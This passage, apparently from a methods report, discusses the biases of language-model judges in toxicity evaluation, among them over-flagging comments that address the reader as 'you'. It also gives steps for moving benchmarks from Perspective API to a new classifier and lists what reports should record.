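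Changing only the judge's scale also moved its average rating by up to 0.93 points, and changing only its model moved it by up to 0.53. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated too high, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". Longer prompts with examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12. Six models each ranked first in at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four but ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three judges based on different models reduced the bias by about 35%.

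A judge can have a small average bias and still make systematic errors on certain texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. The models often flagged comments just for addressing someone directly. Claude Haiku 5.5 called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often each rater flagged comments that most crowd workers had judged harmless.

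| Rater | Comments without "you" | Comments with "you" or "your" four or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |

By Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while by the crowd workers' labels it fell by 0.12 points. Haiku's labels showed this false rise because people address each other more often deep in a thread. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, about two thirds of the rise disappeared.

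Haiku did not over-flag "you" in the one set of chatbot dialogues tested. Chatbots often address their users, so a judge that over-flags "you" could make a conversational model look more toxic than one that writes impersonally. An evaluator should still check for this with the judge and models in question.

High overall agreement doesn't rule out such errors. Yue and Vance prove that a rater with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.9 out of 1 with the crowd could still report a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level to a rise of 1.65. Of the seven language models they tested, the two Claude models agreed best with the crowd when all seven flagged the same share of comments, but they also distorted the trend most. Evaluators therefore need to compare error rates across the kinds of text in which their models differ, such as formal and casual answers.

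The two studies seem to disagree about how reliable judges are because they measured different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for ratings of sentences written to cover a range of toxicity. Yue and Vance counted yes-or-no verdicts on real comments, of which the crowd judged 7.6% toxic and Haiku 22%. A judge can be close on an average rating and still misclassify far too many texts. Yue and Vance's test is closer to measuring a chatbot's toxic rate, since most chatbot output is harmless.

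Using a judge also doesn't automatically solve the problem of changing versions. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective because an outside service can change or go offline, but they chose Claude Haiku as the judge, which is also an outside service. Haiku was one of the four models under evaluation too, so it scored its own answers. An open model with saved weights, from a different developer than the models under test, would have avoided both problems.

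### How to change over

An evaluator who still has access to Perspective should use the remaining weeks to score as many stored generations as possible, because texts scored by both tools are the only direct link between the old results and the new ones. The changeover then has six steps:

1. **Choose a fixed set of texts.** It should contain generations from several old and current models, along with their prompts. Without access to Perspective, the evaluator can use generations that already have scores or public texts from the archive.
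2. **Score the set with the new classifier.** Fix its version first. If it reads whole answers, score long ones both whole and cut to the length that Perspective read, to see how much of the change comes from length.
3. **Have people label a sample.** Draw texts from every score range of both classifiers, with extra texts on which the two disagree, and weight the results accordingly.
4. **Choose a new threshold.** A score of 0.5 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another. Use half of the labelled texts to choose the threshold and the other half to measure the error rates.
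5. **Rescore all stored generations and prompts.** Regroup the prompts by their new scores, and recalculate every metric from the individual texts.
6. **Report both series.** Show the old and new results side by side for every model that has both.

In the fourth step, it is better to base the new classifier's threshold on human labels, even if the reported rate jumps. Choosing the threshold at which it flags as many texts as Perspective did would avoid the jump, but this treats Perspective's toxic rate as correct, and the two classifiers may still flag different texts.

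The invented results below show why the two series should stay separate.

| Classifier | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | – |
| New classifier | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

An evaluator who continued the first row with the new classifier's 2027 result would report a rise from 2.0% to 2.4%, although the new classifier's own results fall from 3.0% to 2.4%. The new classifier's rate is 1.5 times Perspective's for all three earlier models, so dividing 2.4% by 1.5 gives a plausible Perspective rate of 1.6% for 2027. But nobody can check whether that ratio holds for the 2027 model, so an evaluator who publishes the 1.6% should label it an extrapolation.

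If nobody kept the old generations, the evaluator can sample new ones from the old model, provided it is still available with the same settings. Otherwise, the old result should stay in its own table. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating scores for unreleased generations as outdated and not safely comparable.

After the changeover, the evaluator can detect further drift by rescoring a control set, which is a fixed set of texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers do this whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier models if the control set's results have changed. Some variation is normal with a language-model judge. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, 2.4% of its flags changed. The evaluator should therefore score the control set twice at the start to measure how much results vary without an update.

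### What to record

Small differences in procedure can make results incomparable even with the same classifier. Gehman and colleagues' paper defines a score of 0.5 or higher as toxic, while their code requires a score above 0.5. HELM used the score for the first passage Perspective picked out instead of the score for the whole text. HELM also counted identical toxic generations only once but divided by the total number of generations, including duplicates, so a model that gave the same insult five times out of five would have a toxic rate of 20%.

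A report should therefore record:

- the model under test, with its version, system prompt and sampling settings
- the prompt set, and the scores used to divide it into toxic and non-toxic prompts
- the classifier's exact version, or the dates of scoring if the provider gives no version
- for a language-model judge, the full prompt, the rating scale and the model's settings
- the category scored, and whether the scored text included the prompt or was cut short
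- the threshold, including whether a score equal to it counts as toxic
- the number of generations per prompt, and the treatment of duplicates, refusals and failed requests
- the number of human labels, the instructions to raters, their agreement, and the classifier's error rates for each model
- the generations themselves with their individual scores, so that others can rescore them with a later classifier
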